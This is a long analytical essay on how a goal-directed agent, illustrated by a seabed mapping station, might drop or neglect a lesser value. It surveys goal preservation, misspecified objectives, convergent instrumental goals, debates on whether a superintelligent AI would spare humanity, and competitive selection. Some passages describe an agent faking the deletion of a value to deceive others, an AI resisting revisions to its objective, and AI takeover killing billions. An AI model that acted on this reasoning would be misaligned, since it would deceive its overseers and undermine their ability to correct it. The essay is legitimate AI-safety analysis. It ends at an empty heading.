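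Suppose each detour by the station's survey craft loses 1 mapping point, and the station believes that a detour has a 2% chance of finding something worth 20 points. The expected gain is only 0.4 points, so the station drops its exploration routine. If the true chance is 30%, detours would have gained 6 points each on average, but the station will not find this out because it no longer makes them. A self-modifying agent would still keep any exploration it thought worthwhile, while cutting what its designers had added in case its estimates were wrong. Schmidhuber notes that a Gödel machine might even rewrite itself to start doing experiments, if it expected the knowledge to be worth the resources used.

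An agent might cut its ability to learn values for a similar reason. The engineers might be able to correct the reef's mistyped weight from 10 to 50 by sending an instruction. If they did, the station would give up as many as 50 mapping points to save the reef, a net loss of up to 40 under the uncorrected function. Cutting the learning routine would prevent that loss and save a little processing.

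The designers could instead give the station a fixed goal of giving the reef whatever weight the engineers want. An instruction would then be evidence about what the goal requires, and a station that stopped listening to instructions would expect to do worse at its present goal. So the station's reason to cut the routine depends on whether learning changes its goal or improves its knowledge of what that goal requires.

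### The exceptions to goal preservation

The same rule may favour cutting a final value. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro named three circumstances in which an agent would do better to change its utility function. All three arise because a machine has to store the function in physical form.

- The utility function may refer to itself. Omohundro imagined an agent whose utility is the total time for which its stored utility function has the value zero. Its best move is to overwrite the function. He called this a very obscure case and probably not a system that anyone would want to design.
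- The function may take up a significant amount of storage. The agent might then delete portions that it does not expect to use, though Omohundro thought this case unlikely.
- The agent may be in a conflict. It can add a desire for revenge, even at a cost to itself, and then show its new utility function to its opponent as a deterrent. Omohundro credited this case to Carl Shulman.

Bostrom lists four exceptions to goal preservation. Three roughly match Omohundro's: an agent may have preferences about its own goals, its goals may be costly to store or process, and it may gain by letting others see that its goals make it trustworthy. Bostrom adds that others may have preferences about what the agent wants, which gives it a reason to change its goals to satisfy or frustrate those preferences.

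In most of these examples, the agent gains a value, such as revenge, compassion or keeping its word. A preference about its own goals would lead it to remove a lesser value only if it happened to want fewer values. Saving storage is the only reason here that always favours removal, and it would apply even to an agent alone in the world.

### When a clause costs more than it is worth

Bostrom compares the cost of storing or processing a clause only with "the chance that a situation will arise" in which the clause makes a difference. He leaves implicit how *much* difference it would make. Let c be the cost of keeping a clause for the rest of the agent's life, p the chance that the clause will ever change what the agent does for the better, and v the utility at stake if it does. If keeping and deleting are the only options, and deletion itself costs nothing, the agent should delete the clause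 if

c > p·v.

This is the cost-saving rule with c in place of S, p·v in place of L, and K set to zero.

Suppose keeping the reef clause loses the station 0.001 points, and 10 points are at stake if the clause ever matters. If the chance that it will matter is one in a million, p·v is 0.00001. The loss from keeping the clause is a hundred times as large, so the station should delete it. If the chance is one in a hundred, p·v is 0.1 and the station should keep the clause. The two options are equal when the chance is one in 10,000.

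Suppose the station also has a clause against injuring divers. It takes up the same storage as the reef clause and has the same one-in-a-million chance of mattering, but 100,000 points are at stake. Here p·v is 0.1, so the station should keep this clause and delete the reef clause. If we took Bostrom's sentence literally and weighed the storage only against the chance that a clause will matter, we would treat the two clauses alike. A value that almost never applies is therefore safe from this kind of deletion if enough depends on it when it does apply.

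Lexical priority for mapping changes the result, because no benefit to the reef, however large, can make up for a loss of mapping. The station should delete the reef clause if storing it lowers the expected mapping score at all and deleting it does not. The clause is safe if it occupies memory that the mapping could not use, or if the designers allowed the station to accept some loss in its mapping score.

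The clearest candidate for deletion is a clause that can no longer matter. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe an AI that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. (The thesis is Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.) Once the AI proves or refutes the conjecture, half of its utility function becomes irrelevant. Miller and colleagues say that the AI still has no need to change the function unless it wants to free up memory. In the condition, p is zero, so any positive c is a sufficient reason to delete that half. The agent loses nothing by its own standards if its proof is correct.

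Omohundro seems right that storage would seldom matter, since a short clause takes up almost no room in a machine that can also store a map of the seabed. Processing could take more resources, because the station might have to predict the reef's health under every plan it considers, but it could limit this work by checking the reef clause only when its instruments detect a warm current. Deleting the clause also risks a mistake. In the one-in-a-million case, the station gains 0.00099 points by deleting the reef clause. If a mistake could erase the map clause, worth 90 points, the edit is worthwhile only if the chance of that mistake is below about one in 91,000.

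The condition is easier to meet in a small part of a larger system. Suppose the station builds a survey craft with a tiny memory and sends it to a trench a hundred kilometres from any reef. The reef clause would almost certainly never apply during the craft's short life, and the memory could hold soundings instead. The station can leave the clause out of the craft and keep it in its own utility function. The craft then values the reef less than the station does, but the station loses nothing as long as it still controls where the craft goes.

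### Cheaper alternatives to deletion

Keeping a clause in full and deleting it are not the only options. The station could compress the clause, for example by replacing a detailed description of four hundred species with a single measure of living coral. It could also archive the clause in slow, cheap storage and retrieve it if a warm current arrives. Suppose the compressed clause costs 0.000005 points to keep and gives up a tenth of the 10-point stake, while the archived clause costs 0.000002 points to keep and another point to retrieve when the station needs it. The expected costs are then:

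| Option | If p is one in a million | If p is one in a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep in full | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Delete | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| Compress | 0.000006 | 0.010005 |
| Archive | 0.000003 | 0.010002 |

If the chance is one in a hundred, the station should still keep the full clause, but if it is one in a million, archiving is now better than deletion. On these invented figures, deletion is best only if the chance is below about one in 4.5 million, compared with one in 10,000 when the station had only two options. The condition c > p·v therefore shows when a clause takes too many resources to keep in its present form, but not that the agent should delete it.

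An archive works only if the station still has a reason to open it. If the station moved the reef clause to a file and kept a utility function that mentioned only the map, it would have no reason to restore the clause when the warm current came, and doing so would be a loss by its new standards. Miller and colleagues discuss a similar problem for an AI that changes its goal but hides a program to change it back. By the time the program runs, the AI no longer has its old goal, so the reversal has to be involuntary, and an AI that suspected such a program existed would use resources to look for it. The station can avoid this problem by keeping a short entry in its active utility function that assigns value to whatever the archived clause describes.

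A more general objection is that deleting the reef clause frees very little, since the station can switch off the reef-care module without changing what it wants. It can make any other saving too, because it can follow any policy π that a successor without the clause would follow, including one that redirects resources to the map. If nobody else reacts to the contents of the station's utility function, π has the same results in the world whichever station follows it, and the only difference is the resources needed to keep the clause.

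Bostrom makes a similar point in a footnote about evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by what they indicate as well as what they cause. An agent that follows this theory might adopt an altruistic goal because adopting it would be evidence that similar agents elsewhere were doing the same. Bostrom says the agent might get an equivalent outcome without changing its final goals, by choosing at each moment as if it had the altruistic one.

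A change of goal can thus bring only two benefits that a change of behaviour cannot. It can save the cost of the clause, c, and it can change how other agents treat the station, which we can call g. The full condition for deleting a value is

c + g > K + p·v,

where K is the cost and risk of the edit. For a short clause c is tiny, so a strong case for deletion has to come from g.

### When other agents respond to the goal

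Miller and colleagues expect most changes of this kind to meet three conditions. The agent expects to do better by its old utility function, it cares how other agents will interact with it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. In one of their examples, Alice can be nice or mean, and an AI promises to reward her if she is nice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI gains 10 points if Alice is nice and loses 3 if it rewards her. Once Alice has been nice, the AI does better to keep the 10 points than to reward her and be left with 7. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the AI gets nothing. If the AI first gives itself a visible penalty of 5 points for breaking a promise, it will prefer to reward her. Alice can see that, so she is nice, and the AI gets 7 points by its old function instead of 0.

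The AI in this story adds a value, but the same reasoning can favour removing one if somebody else wants it gone. Omohundro wrote in 2013 that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a system defeated in war would rather keep some of its original goals than be completely destroyed. He called the situations in which systems would want to change their utility functions "rare and artificial". When they do arise, a lesser value is an obvious concession. If an opponent demands that the station give up one of its two values and does not mind which, the station will give up the reef, because it would lose at most 10 points that way and could lose 90 by giving up the map.

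Suppose a fishing company wants to trawl near the reef and offers the station energy worth 15 mapping points to stop caring about the reef. In the earlier example, the station expected 94 points if it tended the reef and 88 if it did not. With the payment, deletion brings 88 + 15 = 103 points by the present utility function, so the station should accept. But it could also collect 103 points by promising to stop tending the reef while keeping the reef clause, which might be useful later. The company has a reason to insist on deletion only if it doubts the promise, for example because it cannot watch the station all year round. In that case, g depends on the company finding it easier to inspect the station's goals than to monitor its conduct.

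The station would do better still if it only pretended to delete the clause, because it could take the payment and keep tending the reef, for 94 + 15 = 109 points. Miller and colleagues make the general point that an agent gains more from falsely convincing others that it has changed than from really changing. Others will therefore look for evidence that is hard to fake. An AI might show them its code, rewrite the code so that its goals are easier to read, or submit to a program that reveals only its utility function. If no such evidence is available, the company has no reason to pay, so the station has no reason to delete the clause.

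A good reputation can sometimes replace a change of goal, since an agent that will deal with the same partners again may keep its promises for the sake of future business. Miller and colleagues argue that the ability to self-modify weakens this alternative. An agent that has broken a promise can win back trust by visibly changing its utility function, so it has less to lose from a bad reputation, and its partners know this. If everyone knows that an agent could give itself a strong aversion to lying, its partners may also take its failure to do so as a sign of dishonesty. Similarly, a station might come under suspicion for keeping its reef clause if everybody knew it could delete the clause.

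A lesser value can also attract threats. If the station cares about the reef, someone can threaten to poison it unless the station hands over energy. A station that had visibly deleted this value would be a poor target, but it would also stop tending the reef. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI should instead add a large penalty for giving in to blackmail. If would-be blackmailers can see the penalty, they will probably leave the AI alone, and it can keep the value they would have threatened. But blackmail is hard to define. Miller and colleagues ask how it differs from a negotiator refusing to accept less than 80 dollars out of 100, or a barista refusing to hand over a latte without payment. A station that could not write a penalty precise enough to allow ordinary trade might have to choose between deleting the reef clause and putting up with the threats.

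A series of such bargains can remove a value that the agent would never have given up in a single deal. Miller and colleagues imagine one AI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only thumbtacks. To make an alliance binding, each changes its goals to give equal weight to both products. A powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Suppose that war would leave 20 units of each product, and surrender would leave 100 units of thumbtacks and no paperclips. With equal weights, war is worth 20 and surrender 50, so the allies surrender. By the paperclip AI's original function, war was worth 20 and surrender nothing. It still agreed to both changes, because each was an improvement by the function it had at the time.

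As a safeguard, Miller and colleagues propose that when the paperclip AI gives weight to thumbtacks, it should also make itself unwilling to accept any later change that would leave it worse off by its *original* utility function. Each later change would carry the same restriction, so a new utility function would have to be an improvement by the standards of all the earlier ones. But the safeguard may make alliances harder to form if it makes the survival of the new values depend on the original function. The thumbtack AI wants the paperclip AI's new interest in thumbtacks to be permanent, and it will trust its partner less if a later change could easily erase that interest.

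## When scarcity leaves nothing for a lesser value

A station that keeps the reef in its utility function may still spend no energy on it, and the reef will then die just as if the station had deleted the value. Whether an energy shortage makes this more likely depends on the shape of the utility function. With some ordinary shapes, the reef's share of the energy goes up in a shortage, even though an agent in difficulty might be expected to look after its main goal first.

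### Five utility functions and two budgets

Suppose the station divides R units of energy between mapping, which gets x, and the reef, which gets y, so that x + y = R. R is normally 100 but falls to 10 after a generator failure. The table shows how much energy the reef gets under five utility functions, with its share of the total in brackets.

| Utility function | Reef's energy if R = 100 | Reef's energy if R = 10 |
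|---|---|---|
| 0.9x + 0.1y | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| 0.9 ln x + 0.1 ln y | 10 (10%) | 1 (10%) |
| 0.9 ln(x − 8) + 0.1 ln y | 9.2 (9.2%) | 0.2 (2%) |
| x + 5 ln(1 + y) | 4 (4%) | 4 (40%) |
| Mapping has lexical priority and needs only 60 units | 40 (40%) | 0 (0%) |

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. Going from 1 unit to 2 adds as much utility as going from 50 to 100.

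The function 0.9 ln(x − 8) + 0.1 ln y describes a station whose sonar uses 8 units before it can map anything. Since x = R − y, the station has to choose the y that maximises

0.9 ln(R − 8 − y) + 0.1 ln y.

Moving a little energy to the reef raises the reef term at the rate 0.1/y and lowers the mapping term at the rate 0.9/(R − 8 − y). By Omohundro's resource balance principle, the two rates are equal at the best division:

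0.1/y = 0.9/(R − 8 − y).

Multiplying out gives 0.1(R − 8 − y) = 0.9y, and so

y = 0.1(R − 8).

In effect, the station sets aside 8 units for the sonar and divides the rest nine to one between the sonar and the reef. The reef gets 9.2 units out of 100 but only 0.2 out of 10, and its energy shrinks towards zero as R approaches 8. Below 8 the logarithm is undefined, so the designers would have to specify what the station should do. If no map is possible with so little energy, the station would lose nothing by giving it all to the reef.

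If the sonar has no minimum, the same calculation gives y = 0.1R, so the reef gets a tenth of the energy however little there is. As energy runs short, the station gives less to both values but doesn't abandon either.

With 0.9x + 0.1y, the reef gets nothing from either budget, so the shortage makes no difference. Each unit moved from the reef to mapping loses 0.1 and gains 0.9, so the station keeps moving units until the reef has none. It would do the same if the weights were 0.51 and 0.49. But a small weight does not always have this result. If a unit of energy did ten times as much good at the reef as in mapping, it would be worth 1 at the reef and 0.9 in mapping, and the reef would get everything.

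With x + 5 ln(1 + y), each unit of mapping is worth 1 point, while an extra unit for the reef is worth 5/(1 + y). The two are equal at y = 4, so the best split gives the reef 4 units and mapping the rest. When the budget falls from 100 to 10, the entire cut therefore comes out of mapping. With 100 units, the map contributes 96 points and the reef about 8, so the reef is the lesser value. With 10 units, the map contributes 6 points and the reef still contributes about 8.

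Economists call a good a luxury if people spend a larger share of their income on it as they grow richer. A value that gets some energy when energy is plentiful and none when it is scarce fits this definition, because its share falls to zero as the budget shrinks. Scarcity by itself therefore removes a value only when the agent treats that value as a luxury. In these examples, the station treats the reef as a luxury when the sonar has a minimum requirement or when mapping has lexical priority.

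An agent may also switch abruptly from giving a lesser value a rising share of its resources to giving it nothing. Suppose the reef dies unless it gets at least 3 units of energy, and the station's utility is 0.9 ln x, where x is the energy left for mapping, plus 0.1 if the reef lives. With 100 units, saving the reef lowers the mapping term by 0.9 ln(100/97), or about 0.03. That is less than the 0.1 gained, so the station saves the reef. With 10 units, the loss is 0.9 ln(10/7), or about 0.32, and the station lets the reef die. The switch happens at about 28.5 units. Just above that level, the reef gets more than a tenth of the energy, up from 3% at 100 units, but just below it the reef gets nothing. Living things often have minimum requirements of this kind, so a value may not survive a worse shortage even if its share has risen steadily until then.

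### When the higher value can never have enough

Under lexical priority, the reef gets 40 of the 100 units only because mapping can use no more than 60. If mapping could always use more, the reef would get nothing, however many units were available.

The philosopher John Rawls faced the same difficulty in ranking principles of justice. His final statement of them, reproduced in Pomona College's *Rawls's Principles of Justice* (2014), puts equal basic liberties lexically above the principle that governs social and economic inequalities. In section 8 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) explains that a lower-ranked principle does not apply until the higher ones are fully met or do not bear on the case. He concludes that such a ranking makes sense only if the higher principles make limited demands that people can satisfy. He supposes that equal liberty can meet this test. If the principle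 of maximising utility came first, the principles below it would never apply, because there is always more utility to be had.

How much energy the station gives the reef depends largely on how the engineers word the main goal. The station can finish "Map this bay to an accuracy of ten centimetres" and then spend any remaining energy on the reef. If the goal is instead "Map as much of the seabed as possible", the station can never finish, and a reef ranked below mapping would get energy only if mapping had no way to use that energy.

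Even a finite task can use unlimited energy if the station maximises the *probability* of completing it. After 60 units the map may be 99.9% likely to be accurate. If repeating some soundings would raise this to 99.91%, lexical priority requires the station to spend the next unit on that, and then to look for further checks. The reef gets its 40 units only if the designers tell the station to treat 99.9% as good enough, or allow some slack in the mapping score, as in the lexicographic learning procedure described earlier.

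### From starvation to deletion

If a lesser value gets no energy now, the station will still act on it again once energy becomes plentiful. But if the shortage is permanent, the clause for that value may never affect the station's behaviour again, and under the storage-cost condition the station then has more reason to delete it.

Suppose the generator is beyond repair and the station, which gives mapping lexical priority, expects to live on 10 units a year until it shuts down. Mapping will take all of them. It seems that the station should erase the reef clause and use the memory for soundings. This conclusion needs four premises:

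- The shortage will last for the rest of the station's life, and the station is almost certain of this.
- The clause affects nothing except how the station divides its energy.
- The memory or processing that the clause takes up would add more elsewhere than the edit costs and risks.
- The station has no cheaper way to keep the value, such as an archive.

Cutting a lesser value can require near certainty that it will never matter again. Using the earlier storage figures, a station that weighed its values against each other would keep the clause if the chance of it mattering again were greater than one in 10,000. It might matter again if, for instance, a supply ship brought a new generator.

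The premise about energy is the hardest to satisfy, because a value can affect decisions other than how much energy to spend on it. Suppose that y, in the station's utility 0.9x + 0.1y, now measures the condition of the reef, whatever the cause. The station spends no energy on reef care. Yet if two survey routes produce equally good maps and one of them covers the reef in silt, it will take the other. It will also give up a unit of mapping to prevent more than 9 units of damage to the reef. If it deleted the clause, it would choose between the two routes arbitrarily and would bury the reef to save a trivial amount of energy. The clause is therefore useful by the station's own standards, even though the reef-care module has been idle for years.

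A strictly lexical station has less reason to keep the clause, since it would delete the clause for any gain in mapping, however small. So the kind of agent most likely to starve a lesser value is also the most willing to delete it. A station that maximizes 0.9 ln x + 0.1 ln y, however, always gives the reef a tenth of the energy, so starvation is never a reason for it to delete the clause.

### A small weight and no weight

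After deletion, the reef would be worse off than if the station had merely neglected it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a related situation, in which a designer gives a robot an objective that omits some of what the designer cares about. In the paper's model, the world has L attributes, each with a lowest possible level, and the designer prefers more of every one. Limited resources restrict which combinations of levels are possible. The robot's objective depends on fewer than L attributes and increases with each of those.

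According to their Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state under the robot's optimisation, every attribute omitted from the robot's objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. The robot would prefer that result, so the world would not yet have reached its final state.

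The robot can destroy something without disliking it. A station that had deleted its reef value would switch off the reef-care module, and it would also quarry the reef if the limestone made good foundations for sonar masts.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a system that recommends content. The designer's utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The model represents users' limited attention by requiring the squares of the four numbers to add up to no more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than community well-being, so the designer puts only those two in the objective. As the system optimizes this objective, overall utility rises at first, levels off and then falls.

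For example, suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 18. The squares add up to 90, which leaves some room for improvement. The system can raise revenue and engagement to about 3.74 each without lowering anything else, which brings the total to 19.5. After that, it can raise them only by lowering the other two. If no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 each and diversity and well-being at zero, for a total of 14.1. The system's objective has more than doubled, from 6 to 14.1, but the designer is worse off than at the start.

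If the objective also includes diversity and well-being, each with a weight of 0.1, the system ends with about 0.7 of each, and the designer's total is 15.5. The best possible total is 20, with all four attributes at 5. The small weights preserve a little diversity and well-being because the resource limit is curved, so the first units of diversity use almost none of the resources. If the limit applied to the sum of the attributes, a weight of 0.1 would preserve nothing, as with the station's 0.9x + 0.1y.

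Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify conditions under which an omission can lower the designer's utility without limit. Roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The reef doesn't meet the last condition because a dead reef cannot get any worse, so on the earlier figures the loss stops at 10 points.

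Omitting a value does no harm if the agent has nothing to gain from reducing it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), whether an incomplete objective is unsafe depends on the task, the environment and the actions available. A station's utility function could safely omit the reef if the station could neither reach it nor use anything from it. Theorem 1 excludes such cases by assuming that every attribute competes with the others for the same limited resources.

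Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider forbidding the robot to change any omitted attribute, but this is hard to do when there are many such attributes and nobody has listed them. They also consider revising the objective regularly. At each revision, the designer includes the attributes for which a little more of the limited resource would do the most good. If the returns on each attribute diminish, resources given to a neglected reef do more good as the reef declines, until the designer puts it back into the objective. Revision is guaranteed to bring an improvement only if the robot wastes nothing and does not change the world too fast for the designer to react. The robot must also accept the revisions, although the argument for goal preservation implies that it has a reason to resist them.

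Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, more directly compare having no concern for something with having slight concern for it. They divide the universe into regions and define an agent's utility as the sum of separate scores for each region. The agent needs resources to act, and some actions produce more resources than they use. Their Theorem 2 applies to an agent that is indifferent to some region. If the agent can do better elsewhere by using resources from that region, every optimal strategy extracts some resources from it.

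Theorem 3 extends this result to an agent that cares about the region a little. Let Δu be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states. If the extracted resources improve the outcome elsewhere by more than Δu, every optimal strategy still extracts something. For the reef, Δu is 10 points. If its limestone would add 11 points to the map, the station will take some. If it would add only 9, the theorem doesn't apply and the reef may be safe. If the station didn't value the reef at all, a gain of 0.001 points would be enough. The theorem doesn't imply that the station will ruin the reef, because it might find all the stone it needs in coral that is already dead.

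Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits that are 0, 1 or burned. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy, which the agent can use to change a 0 elsewhere to a 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible but gives some regions more weight than others. If a region has zero weight and there are enough 0s to change elsewhere, the agent burns every bit in that region except perhaps one.

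With positive weights, the agent does not always sacrifice the least important region first. Suppose there are three regions with one bit each and weights of 1, 5 and 10, and only the bit in the region with weight 1 is already a 1. The agent needs energy to change the bit in the region with weight 10. If it burns the bit in the region with weight 1, it ends with 10 points. It does better to burn the bit in the region with weight 5, which is a 0 and contributes nothing, because it then ends with 11. Without the region with weight 5, the agent would burn the bit in the least important region. A lesser value may therefore be safe as long as the agent can burn something useless instead.

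### Would a slight concern for humans be enough?

Writers on AI risk disagree about what a very powerful AI would do with humanity if its main goals had nothing to do with people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that it would kill everyone if it were completely indifferent to them. Such an AI could take the energy in living things as well as the Sun's energy. It would leave the biosphere alone only if harvesting it took more energy than it yielded.

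Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. His paper with Benson-Tilsen gives estimates that match this ratio, with about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy per square metre of land and about 10⁷ joules of sunlight per square metre a day. Burning all life on land would therefore give the AI about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on that land. This is a small, one-off gain, but it would be reason enough for an agent indifferent to that life. Soares adds that Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the Sun to collect its energy, and that people who had built one superintelligence might build another to compete with it.

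Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that the size of the gain matters. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth, so little that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide the matter. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, since the world economy produces somewhat more than $100 trillion. Most human societies would spend far more than that on minor concerns, such as helping aliens or respecting gods they don't believe in. Christiano expected the preferences of AI systems to be messy too, and he knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that they wouldn't care about humans at all. On the threat of a rival superintelligence, he thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation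 could guard against humans with much less than a trillionth of its resources.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, answers people who think that humans will be safe because the solar system has plenty of energy for everyone. He compares leaving a gap in a shell around the Sun, so that light can reach Earth, with asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of his $170 billion. The arithmetic is correct. Earth has a radius r of about 6.4 million metres and lies at a distance d of about 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts

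πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.55 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. The same fraction of $170 billion is about $77. Sunlight is an income and Arnault's fortune is a stock of wealth, but this does not spoil the comparison. If the fortune earned 5% a year, the equivalent would be just under $4 a year for ever.

One part in 2.2 billion lies within Christiano's range, so he and Yudkowsky roughly agree about how much an AI would have to give up. Yudkowsky argues that wealth gives nobody a reason to buy something they don't want. He also doesn't think humans could trade for the sunlight, since an AI could probably use it to make things it valued more than anything Earth had to offer.

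One commenter observed that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, which is more than a million times $77. Yudkowsky denies only that Arnault will spend money on goals he does not share. If Arnault gave $77 each to randomly chosen causes, he would run out of money after 2.2 billion gifts, and there are many more possible causes than that. This is a good answer to anyone who relies on the size of the solar system, but it does not address Christiano's view that an AI might want humans to survive. Another commenter criticised the essay for leaving out Christiano's argument.

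Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect an AI to take all the sunlight it can. If training produces a utility function with a hundred odd pieces, at least one of them will probably benefit from every additional bit of energy. But an AI that always benefits from more energy may still spend some of it on its other values. Under x + 5 ln(1 + y), more mapping always adds utility, yet the agent still gives the reef 4 units.

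Suppose the AI's main goal is scored in proportion to the energy the AI collects, with the Sun's entire output worth 1, and the AI also gives some fixed value to the survival of the people now alive. Leaving the gap lowers the main score by 4.55 × 10⁻¹⁰. The AI will therefore leave the gap if it values human survival at a billionth, but not at a ten-billionth. Replacing the proportional score with a logarithm hardly changes the result, because the loss is such a small part of the total. But if human survival ranks lexically below a goal that can always use more energy, the AI will close the gap however small the gain.

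There may also be ways to save people that use less energy than lighting the whole planet. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Food, air and warmth would take much more than that. One commenter on the essay distinguished caring a little from caring enough. An AI might be willing to pay a dollar for someone's survival, but if a habitat in space costs far more, that person would die even though the AI cared. The station likewise lets its reef die because it doesn't value the reef enough to spare 3 units.

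In his reply to Christiano, Soares accepted that an AI was moderately likely to care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". He doubted that this would save actual people, because the AI might satisfy the concern better with an improved imitation. He compared this with people who set out to preserve the environment and then remade it to end the suffering of wild animals. In the Bit Universe, too, an agent that cares about a region fills it with 1s, whatever its inhabitants would have preferred. On this view, exactly what the AI cares about matters more than how much it cares. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about the right thing, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

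Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and he thought the most likely cause was conflict between powerful AI systems. A delay of a few days hardly matters to a civilisation that has the solar system to itself, but in a war it could cause one side to lose a large share of everything. Soares expected any such conflict to be short, because a single AI might quickly gain a decisive advantage. If sparing Earth raised an AI's chance of total defeat by even one percentage point, the expected loss would be about 22 million times the loss from leaving a gap for sunlight, and a concern worth a billionth would be far too small to justify it.

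## When competition removes agents that carry costly values

A value can disappear from a population even if no agent gives it up. Suppose the seabed has room for 1,000 stations, and each station builds replacements that share its utility function before it wears out. At first, 990 stations want both a map and a living reef, and 10 want only a map. The map-only stations use no resources on reefs, so in each generation they build 1% more replacements per station than the others do, and all the replacements compete for the same 1,000 sites. After 462 generations, half the stations want only a map. After 924 generations, only 10 stations still want a reef, and by about the 1,160th generation the expected number of them is below one.

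Goal preservation doesn't prevent this, because none of these stations has chosen to change its values. Every reef-keeper can pass on its values intact and still be displaced by competitors.

In history the two processes have often happened together. Assadi gives the example of agriculture in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when they fought foragers for it, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. Some foragers died out, which is selection. Others took up farming, which is closer to an agent dropping a value to survive.

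Selection can also work fast. *Technology will destroy human nature* describes a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials for copying it, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated the process. The strands no longer needed to make protein coats, and the shorter ones copied themselves faster. In 74 generations they shrank from 4,500 bases to 220. But RNA has no foresight, and much of the disagreement about selection among intelligent agents is about how much difference foresight makes.

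### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asked whether competition could remove everything people value while minds went on becoming more capable. He points out that humans do not try to maximise their descendants. If they did, many more would donate to sperm banks. They also reproduce slowly, which has allowed wealth to grow faster than population. Uploads, computer emulations of scanned human brains, could copy themselves in days or less, and each copy would be an adult from the start. Unless something limited the copying, their numbers would grow until the average income was close to subsistence. At that income, an upload would have few resources for anything that did not help it earn or copy itself.

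In one of Bostrom's scenarios, competition favours uploads that outsource their mental functions. An upload rents a module to do its arithmetic, then one to put its thoughts into words, and finally one to run its life. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient and gradually lose ground. The result could be a rich and intricate society in which nobody is conscious. In the other scenario, the workers stay conscious, but unbroken drudgery maximises their numbers, so love, jokes, music and sport become rare or vanish. Bostrom thinks we have no strong reason to believe or to reject the assumption that evolution leads to such outcomes by default.

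Play and art might survive if they were useful as advertisements. Biologists explain the peacock's tail as an advertisement, since only a fit bird can sustain one. Bostrom has three doubts about this. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce without mating. Agents may find proofs of quality that use fewer resources, just as lenders trust bank statements more than Rolex watches. And a display that uses many resources can be worthless in itself, as when Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their wealth in public. A station might keep a reef to show that it had energy to spare, but an auditor could check this with far fewer resources by reading the station's energy meter.

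Bostrom also says that losing the competition could mean two things. The agents that still enjoy such activities, which he calls eudaemonic, might run out of resources and die. Or they might survive in the same numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards zero. He counts the second outcome as a disaster too, because of what those resources could have been used for. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives an example of how much value could be lost even if humanity survives. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century, but the future would then be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. Keeping the chance of survival the same but making the future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%. The inputs are rough guesses, though MacAskill says they are close to his own views.

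Bostrom argues that preventing the competitors from arising is not enough. Uploads could check each copy against the original, but learning and new combinations of modules might still change a mind in ways that nobody foresaw. Some people alive today would also happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. So he proposes changing the incentives, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. In the seabed example, a levy of just under 1% on the replacements built by map-only stations would remove those stations' whole advantage.

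He doubts that a free market would do this on its own. The more productive agents might rob the others, or influence governments to favour them. Eudaemonic agents might change their preferences or have offspring with different ones. The survival of eudaemonic life is also a public good, so even if a million people want it, each may leave the others to contribute.

A local levy would not solve the problem either. If one bay protected its reef-keepers and the next did not, the second bay would produce more stations in total and could eventually take over the first. Bostrom concludes that controlling evolution would require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a world government, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or a shared moral code with its own enforcement. He grants that creating one might increase other risks, such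 as permanent oppression. *Technology will destroy human nature* predicts that all such efforts will fail but does not explain why.

Bostrom himself gives a reason to doubt that less efficient agents must die out without a singleton. Intelligent agents, unlike plants, can form alliances, and advanced ones might be able to prove that their commitments were permanent. In a war for resources, some eudaemonic agents could bargain their way into the winning coalition, which would then be unable to abandon them. That coalition would itself be a kind of singleton, and he regards this as a wasteful and risky way to form one.

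### The race for empty space

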